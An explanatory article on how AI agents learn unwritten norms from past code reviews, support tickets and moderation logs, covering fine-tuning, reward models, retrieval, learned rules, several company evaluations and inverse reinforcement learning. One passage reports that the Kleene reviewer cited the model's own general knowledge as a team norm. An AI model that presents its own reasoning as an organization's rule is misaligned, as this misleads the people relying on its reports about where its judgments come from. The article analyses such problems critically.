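# Learning an organization's unwritten norms from its past reviews, tickets and moderation decisions

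## What is in a feedback record, and what makes a norm tacit?

A feedback record is the collection of decisions, comments and outcomes that builds up as people review work, requests or posts. Examples are a software company's code reviews, a customer service department's support tickets and an online forum's moderation log. Organizations keep these records mostly to track who decided what, but some now also use them to train or instruct AI agents, which are AI systems that act on tasks such as reviewing a code change or handling a refund request.

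Learning norms from past records is appealing because much of what an organization knows about its own standards is in no manual. Atlassian, which sells software for teams, supplies its AI code reviewer with a team's past reviews. Its reason, given in *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* (2026), is that experienced colleagues draw on what the team flagged and agreed last time, not on a style guide, and that some team standards exist only in old review conversations. Atlassian is describing its own product, but researchers who design memory systems for agents start from a similar view. According to *Mem++* (2026), people write an organization's history independently of one another, across email, tickets, meeting notes and shared documents. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) adds that much of this material was meant for human readers,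 not for agents.

An agent that learns from such a record can pick up standards that nobody set out to teach it. Some of these are useful, and may be the main reason for using the record, but others are outdated, inconsistent or biased.

### Code reviews, tickets and moderation logs

The three kinds of record have nearly the same fields under different names. Below, "reviewer" means anyone whose judgment is in the record.

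| Field | Code review | Support ticket | Moderation log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | A proposed change to a program | A customer's or colleague's problem | A post or comment |
| Decision | Approve, or ask for changes | Resolve, refuse or pass on | Approve or remove |
| Comment | Notes on particular lines | Messages and internal notes | A short reason, often blank |
| Reviewer | A colleague of the author | The support worker or ticket owner | A moderator, or a bot in place of one |
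| Date | Time of each comment and approval | Time of each change of status | Time of each action |
| What happened next | A revised version, then acceptance | A fix, a reopened ticket, or silence | Sometimes a reversal |

*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how code review at Google fills these fields. A developer sends a change to one or more colleagues, who attach comments to specific lines. The developer must address comments marked "unresolved", while "resolved" comments may be optional advice. The developer uploads a new version or replies, and the reviewer finally marks the change "LGTM", for "looks good to me". The study drew on about 9 million changes and 13 million comments. The median change had one reviewer, so most approvals in that record are one person's judgment. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bird and Bacchelli)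 reports that reviews at Microsoft had less to do with defects than people expected. Developers at Google described review as a place to "build, establish, and evolve norms".

A ticket typically has an owner, a status (active, resolved, closed), a resolution such as "Fixed" or "Won't Fix", and an audit trail of edits. In customer support, the record often includes the conversation. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) uses data on 5,172 support workers, including the text of their chats, how long each chat took and whether it solved the customer's problem.

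The best-documented moderation logs come from Reddit, where volunteers do most of the moderating in topic forums called subreddits. For *The Gray Area* (2026), Alipour, Phadke and colleagues collected 4.3 million log entries from 24 subreddits that had chosen to publish them. The log keeps every action in order, so a reader can trace reversals, such as when a bot removes a comment over a forbidden word, a moderator restores it, and another moderator removes it again. Bots took 44% of the actions, so much of the log records word filtering rather than human judgment.

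### What the records leave out

Cases that nobody looked at are the hardest gap to see. A moderation log lists the comments that somebody acted on. A comment with no entry may have been acceptable, or no moderator may have read it. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, worked without logs. They copied public Reddit comments as they appeared and checked a day later which ones had been replaced by a "removed" notice. They collected the text of about 4.6 million removed comments this way over ten months, but they could not tell which of the surviving comments a moderator had read and accepted.

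A norm can also be missing from the record because everyone has learned it. Sadowski and colleagues found that developers in their first year at Google typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving ones. The researchers attributed this to reviewers having fewer questions for people who know the code. If experienced staff also receive fewer comments partly because they have stopped making the mistakes, then a norm that everyone follows will draw hardly any comments, however much the team cares about it.

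Records also often lack a written reason for the decision. In the Reddit logs, Alipour and colleagues found interpretable reasons for only 594,000 of 3.7 million comments, or about 16%. Even a clear decision may have had little to do with the case it is attached to. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put the entire conversation thread under review.

Finally, people also give feedback by talking. Sutherland and Venolia (2009), in *Can Peer Code Reviews be Exploited for Later Information Needs?*, surveyed developers and testers at Microsoft and found that about half of all review communication happened live. Only 18% of the information from live reviews remained accessible to anyone besides the author and the reviewer, compared with 32% for email and other delayed exchanges.

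In *The Secret Life of Bugs*, Aranda and Venolia (2009) reconstructed the histories of ten recently closed bugs at Microsoft, first from the tickets and other electronic traces, then by interviewing 26 people. The tickets were wrong or misleading in seven cases and incomplete in all ten. One was marked "Won't Fix" when it should have been marked "By Design". That error would seriously mislead a learner, because it records intended behavior as a defect the team tolerated. In a follow-up survey with 110 replies, the ticket's listed owner had driven the work in only 34% of cases and had nothing to do with it in 11%.

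The reasons for decisions were the hardest thing to recover. In one of the ten cases, a group decided against a fix while it was meeting face to face every day and discussing most bugs for a minute or less. The reasons for decisions like that one could be learned only through interviews.

Ten bugs at one company is a small sample, and tools have improved. By 2018 Google's review tool logged even page views, but it couldn't log what people did outside the tool.

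### Written rules, enforced norms and tacit norms

A *written rule* is a standard the organization has stated in a policy, style guide or rule list. An *enforced norm* is the standard that best describes which cases reviewers approved, rejected or corrected. The two can be the same. An enforced norm that no written rule states is a *tacit norm*.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues used "norm" in much this way. They treated norms as the themes that emerge from moderators' removals, and compared rules to the front of a stage and norms to the back. Moderators sometimes turn a norm they have been enforcing quietly into a posted rule. They cite an earlier count in which about half of all subreddits had no explicit rules of their own, so any norm specific to one of those subreddits had to be tacit. Some of the norms they found would surprise a newcomer. For example, moderators in certain groups of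 subreddits tended to remove comments that only expressed thanks.

An enforced norm is someone's interpretation of what reviewers did, based on the record. That interpretation can be wrong, and it need not match anything a reviewer had in mind.

### Why people cannot simply write the norms down

A norm may be unwritten because nobody got round to writing it down, or because the people who follow it can't put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi began *Tacit Knowing* (1962) from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, even if her theory of it is entirely wrong. Judgment can work the same way. A medical student learns symptoms from a textbook but learns to diagnose at the bedside. We recognize a familiar face at a glance, though any description we could give would fit millions of other people.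 Polanyi argued that we rely on the details while attending to the whole, and that when we turn our attention to the details we lose our sense of what they add up to.

Polanyi also answered the objection that if people can teach a skill, they must be able to put it into words. He replied that a teacher who points to examples leaves a gap, which the pupil has to bridge by an effort of intelligence. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher was unable to say. An AI system that learns from past decisions is in the pupil's position. Each decision serves as a *demonstration*, an observed decision from which a learner tries to infer the standard behind it. The system may infer a different standard from the one the reviewer applied.

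Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether experts' behavior contains more than their explanations do. Earlier researchers had developed a three-step framework for responding to a pupil's mistake from interviews with four expert math tutors. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 320 tutoring conversations that included experts' replies, and had it write its own guidance. Novices then responded to pupils' mistakes after reading one kind of guidance or none. On a ten-point scale, novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts, those with the interview-based framework scored 0.43 below, and those with the model's guidance scored about the same as the experts. The difference between the two kinds of guidance was statistically significant.

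Most of that difference was in tone. Novices with the model's guidance wrote more caring replies, but not clearly more useful ones. The guidance had separate steps for acknowledging the pupil's effort and ending on encouragement, while the interview-based framework listed these only among many options. So the experts apparently did something regularly that they played down in their own account. The exact numbers are doubtful because a language model did the scoring, and in a companion test it rated GPT-4o's unguided replies about as highly as the experts' own.

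Polanyi's cyclist cannot say what she does. People may also say one thing and do another, which is the subject of Chris Argyris and Donald Schön's *Theory in Practice* (1974), quoted at length in Gall's *Implications of Argyris & Schon's Theory in Practice* (2001). Someone asked how he would behave in a given situation will usually give his *espoused theory*, the one he claims to follow. His *theory-in-use* governs what he does. The two may conflict, and he may not know it. An encyclopedia article on *Chris Argyris* gives the example of a worker who rushes out of the office saying that a client has a crisis, when he is really bored with his paperwork.

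Argyris and Schön compared inferring a theory-in-use from behavior to inferring grammar from speech. Speakers follow a grammar they could not recite, and anyone writing it down has to allow for slips and for habits that contradict each other. Organizations also have theories-in-use, and on this account each member has only an incomplete picture of the whole. A manager who asks staff what the norm is will therefore collect partial espoused theories.

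A written rule is roughly an organization's espoused theory, and an enforced norm is the closest approximation to its theory-in-use that a record can supply. It is an approximation because a theory-in-use is supposed to produce the behavior, while an enforced norm only fits it. "Tacit norm" is also a broader term than Polanyi's "tacit knowledge". It covers standards that no reviewer could articulate, as well as standards that everybody in the office could state but nobody has written down, perhaps because they would look bad in writing.

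### What a language model is

Agents of this kind generally run on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. Developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, adjusting its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. An organization can then adapt the finished model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on chosen examples, such as past requests paired with the decisions on them. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it affects every later case. The organization can instead leave the weights unchanged and add text to the model's input alongside each case. That text might be a written policy, similar past cases that software has looked up (*retrieval*), or a *learned rule*, an instruction in plain language that software has drawn from the record. People can read the input, but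 a norm learned through fine-tuning is not written out anywhere. Either way, nobody has to state the norm beforehand. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain, conventional software needs a programmer to spell out each step, while machine learning infers what to do from examples.

### An invented refund record

Suppose a shop has a record of 10,000 refund decisions. Each entry gives the dates, the decision and the support worker who made it, and some entries have a comment. The shop's written rule allows refunds for 30 days after purchase. Of the 10,000 requests, 9,000 arrived in time and the other 1,000 arrived between day 31 and day 45. Support workers granted some of the late requests and refused others. The shop has no written policy on exceptions, so any standard that separates the late requests they granted from those they refused is a tacit norm.

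The shop's owner might want an agent to learn the good sense of experienced staff from this invented record, but an agent that copies decisions could also learn habits the owner doesn't want. Some of the late refunds may have been sensible exceptions, and others may have been mistakes. Some may follow a *stale norm*, one that the record shows but the organization no longer holds, such as a holiday extension that a former manager liked and the shop has since dropped. Support workers may also have been more generous to customers from certain postcodes, and a postcode can be a *proxy*, a recorded feature that stands in for another one, such as ethnicity. All of these would appear in the record as a late request marked "granted", so an agent trained to match the entries would be counted as correct for reproducing every one of them.

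## How does a model take up norms from past decisions, and does it help?

The owner of the invented shop can also get an agent to follow the refund record by training a *reward model*, a separate model that scores work by how likely reviewers are to accept it. The owner can then use the scores to filter the agent's output or to train the agent further. The choice among fine-tuning, retrieval, learned rules and a reward model affects how easily anyone can find a norm and correct it.

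| Route | Where the norm is stored | Who can read it | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | In the agent's weights | Nobody directly; people can only test what the agent does | Train again on different examples |
| Reward model | In the reward model's weights, and in the agent's if developers train it on the scores | Nobody directly, though people can inspect the scores | Relabel the examples and train again |
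| Retrieval | In the record itself | Anyone with access to the past cases | Add, correct or delete cases |
| Learned rules | In a list of instructions | Anyone with access to the list | Edit, disable or delete a rule |

### Fine-tuning on decisions

Write *x* for everything the record shows about a case and *y* for the decision. A model with weights θ gives each possible decision a probability, p(y | x). Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*, which for N past decisions is

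$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the decision the reviewers made. If the output is a written comment instead of a yes or no, the same formula applies to each piece of text in turn.

Suppose 100 of the late requests in the invented record look identical to the model, and support workers granted 70 of them. If the model gives such a request probability p of being granted, these cases add −(70 log p + 30 log(1 − p)) to the total loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives 70/p = 30/(1 − p), so the best value is p = 0.7. With natural logarithms, the average loss on these requests is 0.61 at p = 0.7, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. The same calculation works for any group of identical cases, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities for each kind of case equal the shares of past decisions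 that went each way.

The formula doesn't account for whether the 70 refunds were a good idea. The outcome also depends on how the agent uses the probability of 0.7. If it always takes the likelier decision, it will grant all 100 requests and turn a common habit into a fixed policy. If it grants each request at random with probability 0.7, it will grant about 70, but not necessarily the same 70, because whatever distinguished those customers is missing from *x*.

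Real models only approach this optimum. Few cases are exactly alike, so a model has to extend what it learned from one case to similar ones. Which cases it treats as similar depends largely on its earlier training.

Developers can change the frequencies by choosing the examples. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, fine-tuned models at Meta to write the code fix that a reviewer's comment calls for. They started with about 5,000 comments, each paired with the fix an engineer had made. Experts kept only the 2,900 pairs in which the comment was clear and the fix addressed it, even though the researchers had already excluded code that failed automated checks. Another model selected most of the 64,000 pairs in the final training set.

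On 206 test comments, the model trained on the large set exactly reproduced the engineer's fix 68% of the time, compared with 63% for a version trained on the 2,900 pairs and 59% for GPT-4o, which had no training on Meta's code. The fine-tuned models also learned some of Meta's coding habits. Where GPT-4o used an outdated PHP function, they used the modern equivalent that Meta's engineers prefer. This can't be credited entirely to the review data, because the fine-tuned models had also trained on Meta's internal code. The increase from 63% to 68% is better evidence that more review data helps, though it amounts to only 10 comments, and the model trained on the large set could also read longer inputs.

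### Training a reward model on accepted and rejected work

Reward models often use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If A and B are two responses to the same case, and r(A) and r(B) are their scores, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a reviewer prefers A as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

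A piece of work that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, so it also fits how often reviewers preferred one piece to another. If they chose A over B in 70% of comparisons, the best-fitting gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Adding ten points to every score changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. A high score therefore does not by itself mean that a piece of work is acceptable.

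The formula needs two responses to the same case, which feedback records do not always contain. Code review can supply a pair when a reviewer objects to one version of a change and accepts the next, although the author may have altered other things in between. The invented refund record has only one decision per request. Pairing a granted request with a different customer's refused one would mix up the quality of the decision with the customer's circumstances. When each case has only one verdict, developers can instead train a classifier to estimate the probability that reviewers will accept a piece of work.

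Atlassian built a classifier of this kind, called a comment ranker, for its AI code reviewer. The reviewer drafts comments on a change, and the ranker blocks those with low scores. Atlassian fine-tuned it on more than 53,000 of the reviewer's own comments, labeling each by whether the code's author later changed the line it was attached to. With the ranker in place, 40% to 45% of comments led to such a change, close to the roughly 45% Atlassian found for its human engineers' comments.

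The ranker is given the text of a comment but not the code, so it can learn which kinds of comment developers usually act on but cannot check whether a comment is right. What it learned also depended on whose reactions Atlassian had recorded. The first version used about 10,000 comments from a limited number of repositories (a repository holds a project's code). When Atlassian switched the reviewer on for all its repositories, the share of comments that led to a change fell from about 40% to 33%, evidently because the first teams' reactions did not predict other teams' reactions well. The share recovered after Atlassian retrained the ranker on the larger set.

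Developers can also train the agent with a reward model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the usual process, in which people rank a model's outputs and developers train a reward function on the rankings. The makers of the customer-support tool in their study used a similar process to favor replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right documentation. Those norms came from the developer's priorities, so a model trained on a feedback record may also contain norms that didn't come from the record.

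### Retrieving similar cases

*LAURA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that looks up past reviews. The software converts each code change into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar changes get similar lists. It compares a new change with nearly 300,000 stored ones and picks the closest match from the same repository and the closest in the same programming language. It then adds both, with the comments people made on them, to the model's input. For very long changes, it adds only the same-language match.

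Four experienced developers compared the output on 384 changes with what a human reviewer had written. With the full system, GPT-4o's comments were correct or at least helpful in 42.2% of cases, compared with 37.8% without the past reviews. DeepSeek v3, another model from 2024, scored 40.4% and 37.0%. The models scored about 30% with no help, so past reviews account for only part of the gain. The system also supplied more of the surrounding code and detailed instructions on how to review. Without the instructions, the model occasionally commented on the old example instead of the new code.

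Retrieval leaves the norm unstated. The model infers it each time from the few past cases the search returns, so the outcome can depend on which cases those are. In the invented shop, an agent may grant a late request if the search returns two that were granted, but refuse the same request if it returns two refusals. Corrections take effect immediately, without retraining, but the owner has to find every case that reflects the unwanted norm. Deleting one refund made under the former manager's holiday extension does little if 50 others remain.

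### Learned rules

Learned rules are norms inferred from past decisions and written out in words. Organizations can extract such rules to audit their records, but here the purpose is to instruct an agent. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes Kleene, a system at the Japanese real-estate technology company GA technologies. Kleene takes its rules from old review conversations, whereas Google's AutoCommenter applies best-practice documents that people wrote.

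A language model first screens the conversations for points that seem general and valuable enough to reuse. To test whether a point needs recording, a model then reviews the original code change up to three times with the human comment hidden. If it raises the same issue, the system is designed to drop the conversation. In 627 of 974 recorded tests, the model never raised the issue.

The system drafts rules from the conversations that remain, merges duplicates and checks each draft on two examples, the original change and an invented one. It makes a rule more specific if the reviewing model, given that rule, misses the problem in the original change, and more general if the model misses the problem in the invented one. The system does not check whether the model wrongly flags a problem when a rule does not apply, so the procedure may favor rules that are too broad.

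Anyone at the company can read the resulting rules, but they contain more than what reviewers said. The researchers took 12 rules and traced the 56 clauses that later AI comments had cited as reasons. Only two clauses were explicit in the original conversations. Another 38 added conditions or steps to something a reviewer had said, and the researchers found no corresponding passage for the other 16. In one case, a reviewer had suggested a maximum and minimum number of items in a list, and the rule added an explanation of how resource use grows with each extra item. Two months later, Kleene cited that explanation when it objected to an error notification inside a loop. The objection may well have been sound, and the author's code did change, but Kleene had presented the model's general knowledge of programming as a team norm. The 12 rules were not a random sample, and a model classified the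 clauses, though one of the researchers judged its work sound for 11 of the 12 rules.

Asada and colleagues also tested whether rewriting a conversation as a rule helps more than supplying the conversation itself. They constructed ten code changes, each with a problem covered by one of five rules. A model with no added knowledge fully identified the problem in three of them, compared with eight when it was given the raw conversation and all ten when it was given the rule. The conversation alone therefore provided most of the benefit, and a gap of two cases is too small to show that rules are better. Rules did seem to help with exceptions. In five further cases where an exception applied, the model wrongly requested a change in four when it had the conversation and in two when it had the rule. That test favored the rules, however, because the researchers wrote the cases with the rules in view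 and chose only rules that state an exception.

Over 65 days of everyday use, Kleene's comments cited 259 of the 464 rules in place in the repositories where it ran. For 94 rules, at least one comment was followed by a recorded code change. The logs don't show whether the 205 uncited rules were irrelevant to the code that came up or the model overlooked them.

Bugbot, an AI code reviewer from the software company Cursor, keeps revising its rules after people start using them. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, lists three kinds of feedback that it learns from:

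- reactions, such as a downvote on one of Bugbot's comments;
- replies in which developers explain what was wrong with a comment;
- comments by human reviewers on problems that Bugbot missed.

Bugbot turns these into candidate rules and keeps checking them against new changes. It can activate a candidate once enough supporting feedback has built up, and only active rules influence reviews. If an active rule keeps drawing negative feedback, Bugbot can disable it. Teams can also edit or delete rules. Disabling rules based on feedback should remove the ones that annoy people, but a rule that developers obey without comment draws no negative feedback, even if the team no longer agrees with it.

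Some users want more control over the rules Bugbot learns. In *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, a request on Cursor's forum, one team said it keeps its written rules under version control so that colleagues can review every edit. Bugbot's learned rules lived only in Cursor's dashboard, where they could duplicate or contradict the written ones. The team asked for a way to export them, a link from each rule to the feedback that produced it, and an option to require human approval before a rule becomes active. Another user replied that a script could copy the rules into the repository. This is a single exchange, but it suggests that a readable rule is less useful if nobody can see who changed it, when, or on what evidence.

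### Did learning from top performers help support workers?

The best evidence of benefit on the job comes from the customer-support study. During chats, the tool gave support workers suggested replies and links to technical documents, which they could ignore. Its makers fine-tuned an early GPT model on past conversations labeled with outcomes, such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. They also flagged conversations handled by workers the employer considered "top" performers. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, training on those workers' text was meant to capture habits that are hard to measure, such as asking clarifying questions and calming a tense customer.

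With labels like these, a model can learn what top performers did in chats that ended well, rather than what support workers usually did. But the labels also reflect the employer's idea of a top performer. This employer paid bonuses largely for the number of chats per hour and the share resolved. If a firm rates its staff on speed, the top-performer label will pick out fast workers, including any who are fast because they skip checks.

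The employer introduced the tool mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter, giving workers access at different times. The researchers could therefore compare changes in each worker's performance with those of colleagues who did not have it yet. Access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, from about two. Less skilled workers gained about 30%, and the bottom fifth gained 36%. The top fifth solved no more problems per hour than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. We would expect this pattern if the tool passed on the habits of good workers, since the best workers already had those habits and the tool may have distracted them.

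Managers chose who got access first, so the rollout was not randomized. The results held when the analysis used each team's start date instead of each worker's, and a pilot with 22 treated workers found effects of similar size.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the record. The researchers compared work with and without the tool, which also offered fluent English and quick access to documents. A general-purpose model with no training on the firm's conversations might have achieved some of the same improvement. Two other findings suggest that work habits did spread. After the tool arrived, low-skilled workers' chats became more like high-skilled workers' chats in wording, with a similarity measure rising from 0.55 to 0.61. When the tool broke down, workers who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it.

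Over time, top performers came to follow the model's suggestions about as often as everyone else. Their conversations also serve as training data for later versions, so the record of expert judgment may gradually fill with the model's own suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this as a longer-term risk, though they did not see the tool get worse during the period they studied.

### Are the two groups in Atlassian's trial comparable?

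Atlassian tested the value of past reviews more directly by running its AI code reviewer with and without them. When someone submits a change, the software finds the linked ticket and searches the same repository for a closely similar past ticket. If it finds one, it can add the code changes made for the old ticket and the review comments on them to the model's input.

The trial covered customers' code changes from March 5 to 12, 2026, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 7,777 control runs without past reviews, authors acted on 31.92% of the AI's comments. They acted on 36.86% when the AI had past code changes alone, and on 41.90% in the 875 runs where it had both past code changes and past comments. With both, the AI made slightly fewer comments per run than in the control runs (2.11 against 2.28), but authors still acted on about a fifth more comments per run. The runs with both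 produced about 1,850 comments, so the difference from the control runs is unlikely to be due to chance.

Selection is a much more likely problem. Atlassian describes the 41.90% as the result "when both context types were present", which suggests that the 875 runs are only those where the search succeeded. In an earlier test on stored data, the software found both kinds of material for only 220 of 2,620 issues with valid tickets. A run can qualify only if the team links its tickets properly and has recently done very similar work. These changes may be more routine, and their authors may be more conscientious about review comments whether or not the software uses past material. Atlassian does not say that it limited the control group to changes where the search would also have succeeded.

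The difference between the groups could affect the result as much as the treatment does. In a small trial on Atlassian's own code, limited to changes with linked tickets, the rate without past reviews was 45.9%, already higher than the treated rate in the customer trial. It rose to 59.3% with past reviews, but only 34 runs received them. A fairer design would run the search for every change, hide the results for a random half, and compare only the changes where the search found something.

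The test on stored data made a direct comparison by running the reviewer on the same issues with and without past reviews, but the results were weaker. Precision, the share of the AI's comments that matched what human reviewers had said, rose from 5.9% to 8.3%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.17). The share of issues on which every comment matched rose from 1.4% to 4.5%, or from about 3 issues to 10. This was the only statistically significant result among the twelve that Atlassian lists for its three versions.

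Atlassian also tried adding past cases from other repositories, but decided against it because the gains were no longer significant and the outside examples seemed to confuse the model. This fits the idea that norms are local, though precision still rose by about as much as before, from 5.6% to 8.0%. The evidence for staying within one repository is mostly the smaller gain in perfect scores and a couple of examples that Atlassian examined closely.

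Past reviews probably help Atlassian's reviewer, since all three tests suggest a benefit and some comments clearly drew on old conversations. In one example, the AI flagged an unused class similar to one that a previous reviewer had called dead code. The ten-point improvement is best treated as a high estimate until someone repeats the trial with matched groups.

### Why learned rules cannot explain Bugbot's rise

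When Bugbot came out of beta in July 2025, developers resolved 52% of the bugs it reported before they merged the change into the main program. By April 2026, they resolved 78%. Cursor published the higher figure in the same announcement as learned rules, so readers may easily connect the increase with the rules.

Most of the rise came earlier. Zhao writes that the improvements up to that point came "exclusively" from offline experiments, in which Cursor's staff adjusted Bugbot and kept the changes that raised the rate. *Building a better Bugbot*, a summary of the company's account, describes about 40 major experiments that took the rate from roughly 52% to over 70%. The largest gain came when Cursor let Bugbot choose where to look and which tools to use. The later changes can account for at most eight points, and Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* lists several other changes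 released with the learned rules.

Few projects had many learned rules. Zhao reports that more than 110,000 repositories had learning switched on and that Bugbot had generated more than 44,000 rules, so at least about three in five repositories had none. To find out what the rules contribute, Cursor would need to compare similar repositories with and without them over the same period. It should also hold the rest of the product fixed, since the product keeps changing. By June 2026, for instance, developers could run Bugbot before uploading their code (Cursor, 2026), and bugs they fix at that stage may never be counted.

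### What "acted on" measures

Nearly all these results depend on whether someone acted after the AI commented. Atlassian's ranker counts a change to the commented line, Cursor has a language model judge whether the final code addresses the problem, and Kleene counts comments marked as fixed in its log.

A change to the line a reviewer commented on is weak evidence that the problem was fixed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. If the programmer only reformats the code, the comment becomes "outdated" but the bug remains. A later edit may reject negative numbers but still accept zero, and another may undo a complete repair. Alenezi built artificial revision histories for 441 such problems and applied a measure that treats a comment as resolved once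 its line has changed. The measure counted 72.9% of the versions that still had the problem as resolved. The histories deliberately included partial and reversed repairs, so this is not an estimate of how often the error happens in real projects.

An unresolved comment is also ambiguous. Zhao treats the 48% of early Bugbot reports that developers did not resolve as false positives, but a developer may agree with a report and leave the problem for later. Judging comments by whether developers resolve them also favors small requests. According to Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?*, developers resolve comments about readability, bugs and maintainability 36% to 43% of the time, and comments about design less often, because these tend to need broader changes or more discussion. A ranker trained on such outcomes will learn to hold back design comments, even though experienced reviewers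 may have the most to teach about design.

Sometimes no person judged the comment. Cursor's *Bugbot Autofix* describes a setting that lets an agent add fixes to a developer's change without any interaction. Kleene has a similar mode, which produced 51 of the 190 fixes that followed its rule-based comments. A system that learns from these outcomes may treat one model's agreement with another as evidence of what the team wants.

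Comments that people act on can also slow down reviews, a delay that the measure leaves out. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) studied an AI reviewer at one company, where developers accepted 73.8% of its comments. But the average time to close a change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, though it fell in one of the projects. At Meta, Maddila and colleagues found in a randomized trial that showing AI fixes to reviewers made reviews take over 5% longer, because reviewers stopped to check them. The slowdown disappeared once Meta showed the fixes in full only to the code's author.

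For inherited norms, the main weakness of the "acted on" measure is that it measures compliance. Developers may change their code because a comment is right, because arguing would take longer, or because they are new and assume the AI knows the team's customs. A comment that enforces an outdated norm will score well if people go along with it. In the invented shop, support workers might accept all of an agent's suggestions about late refunds, and the owner would still not know whether the agent had learned good judgment or the former manager's holiday extension.

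## Can a norm be inferred from past decisions alone?

Any set of past decisions fits more than one standard. Suppose four of the late requests in the invented refund record look like this:

| Day of request | Price | Customer's reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | $20 | Item is faulty | Granted |
| 36 | $35 | Item is faulty | Granted |
| 41 | $90 | Changed their mind | Refused |
| 44 | $110 | Changed their mind | Refused |

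A learner could conclude that the shop grants late refunds up to day 40, or for items under $50, or for faulty items. All three rules fit all four decisions, but only the rule about faulty items would grant a refund for a faulty $120 lamp returned on day 42. A larger record would probably include a few requests like this and rule out some of the candidates. More than one would still remain, because some kinds of case never come up. Nobody in the invented record asked for a refund after day 45, so the record fits both a rule that forbids such refunds and a rule that allows them.

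More data helps with this problem, but it doesn't separate the standard a reviewer was trying to apply from any mistakes the reviewer made in applying it, because a decision reflects both.

### Separating what reviewers want from how they err

Reinforcement learning trains software to choose the actions that earn the most reward, where a *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation. *Inverse* reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the case where the observed behavior is optimal. They found that many different reward functions make the same behavior optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes any behavior optimal. To choose among reward functions, they used what they described as a heuristic, preferring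 those under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

Human reviewers are not optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn about people who make systematic errors. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behavior and contains all the person's biases. If π is the person's policy, meaning what they would do in every possible situation, then

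$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer sees the policy π at best, and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. So even if the shop's owner knew how the support workers would decide every imaginable request, the owner couldn't rule out any goal the workers might have from that knowledge alone.

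The usual way out of such problems is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and found that absurd explanations do very well. In the refund example, these would be:

- The support workers want nothing in particular and would decide this way regardless.
- Every decision was exactly what they wanted, so the record contains no mistakes.
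- They wanted the opposite every time and reliably chose the worst option.

A program can build any of these explanations from the decisions with a few extra lines of code, so hardly any explanation that fits can be much shorter. A believable account, such as that the support workers want to be fair but get careless when they are tired, would have to specify how careless and how tired, which probably makes it longer. The opposite account, in which they want to be unfair and their errors run the other way, is about the same length. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that believable accounts are longer. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, although they argue that the result holds in any reasonable one.

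An agent can still predict decisions, because all the explanations above predict the same ones and an enforced norm is only a description of what reviewers did. But the owner may want the agent to keep the sensible exceptions and drop the mistakes, and nothing in the decisions distinguishes the two.

People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that nobody can derive these from behavior alone. Besides the decisions themselves, an organization can use written rules, successful appeals and reviewers' comments. But it still has to assume, for instance, that a reversed decision was a mistake, or that a comment gives the reviewer's real reason.

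### Assumptions that narrow the choice

A common assumption is that people err at random and make costly errors less often than cheap ones. If v(a) is the value of action a to the person choosing, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v(a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(b)}}$$

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. If support workers granted 70 of 100 similar requests, the learner infers that they valued granting 0.85 more than refusing, and it treats the 30 refusals as slips. That is reasonable if the slips were random. But if all 30 happened on Saturdays, when nobody had time to read the customers' explanations, the estimate reflects a staffing problem as well as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated errors of the same kind make this method's estimates inaccurate.

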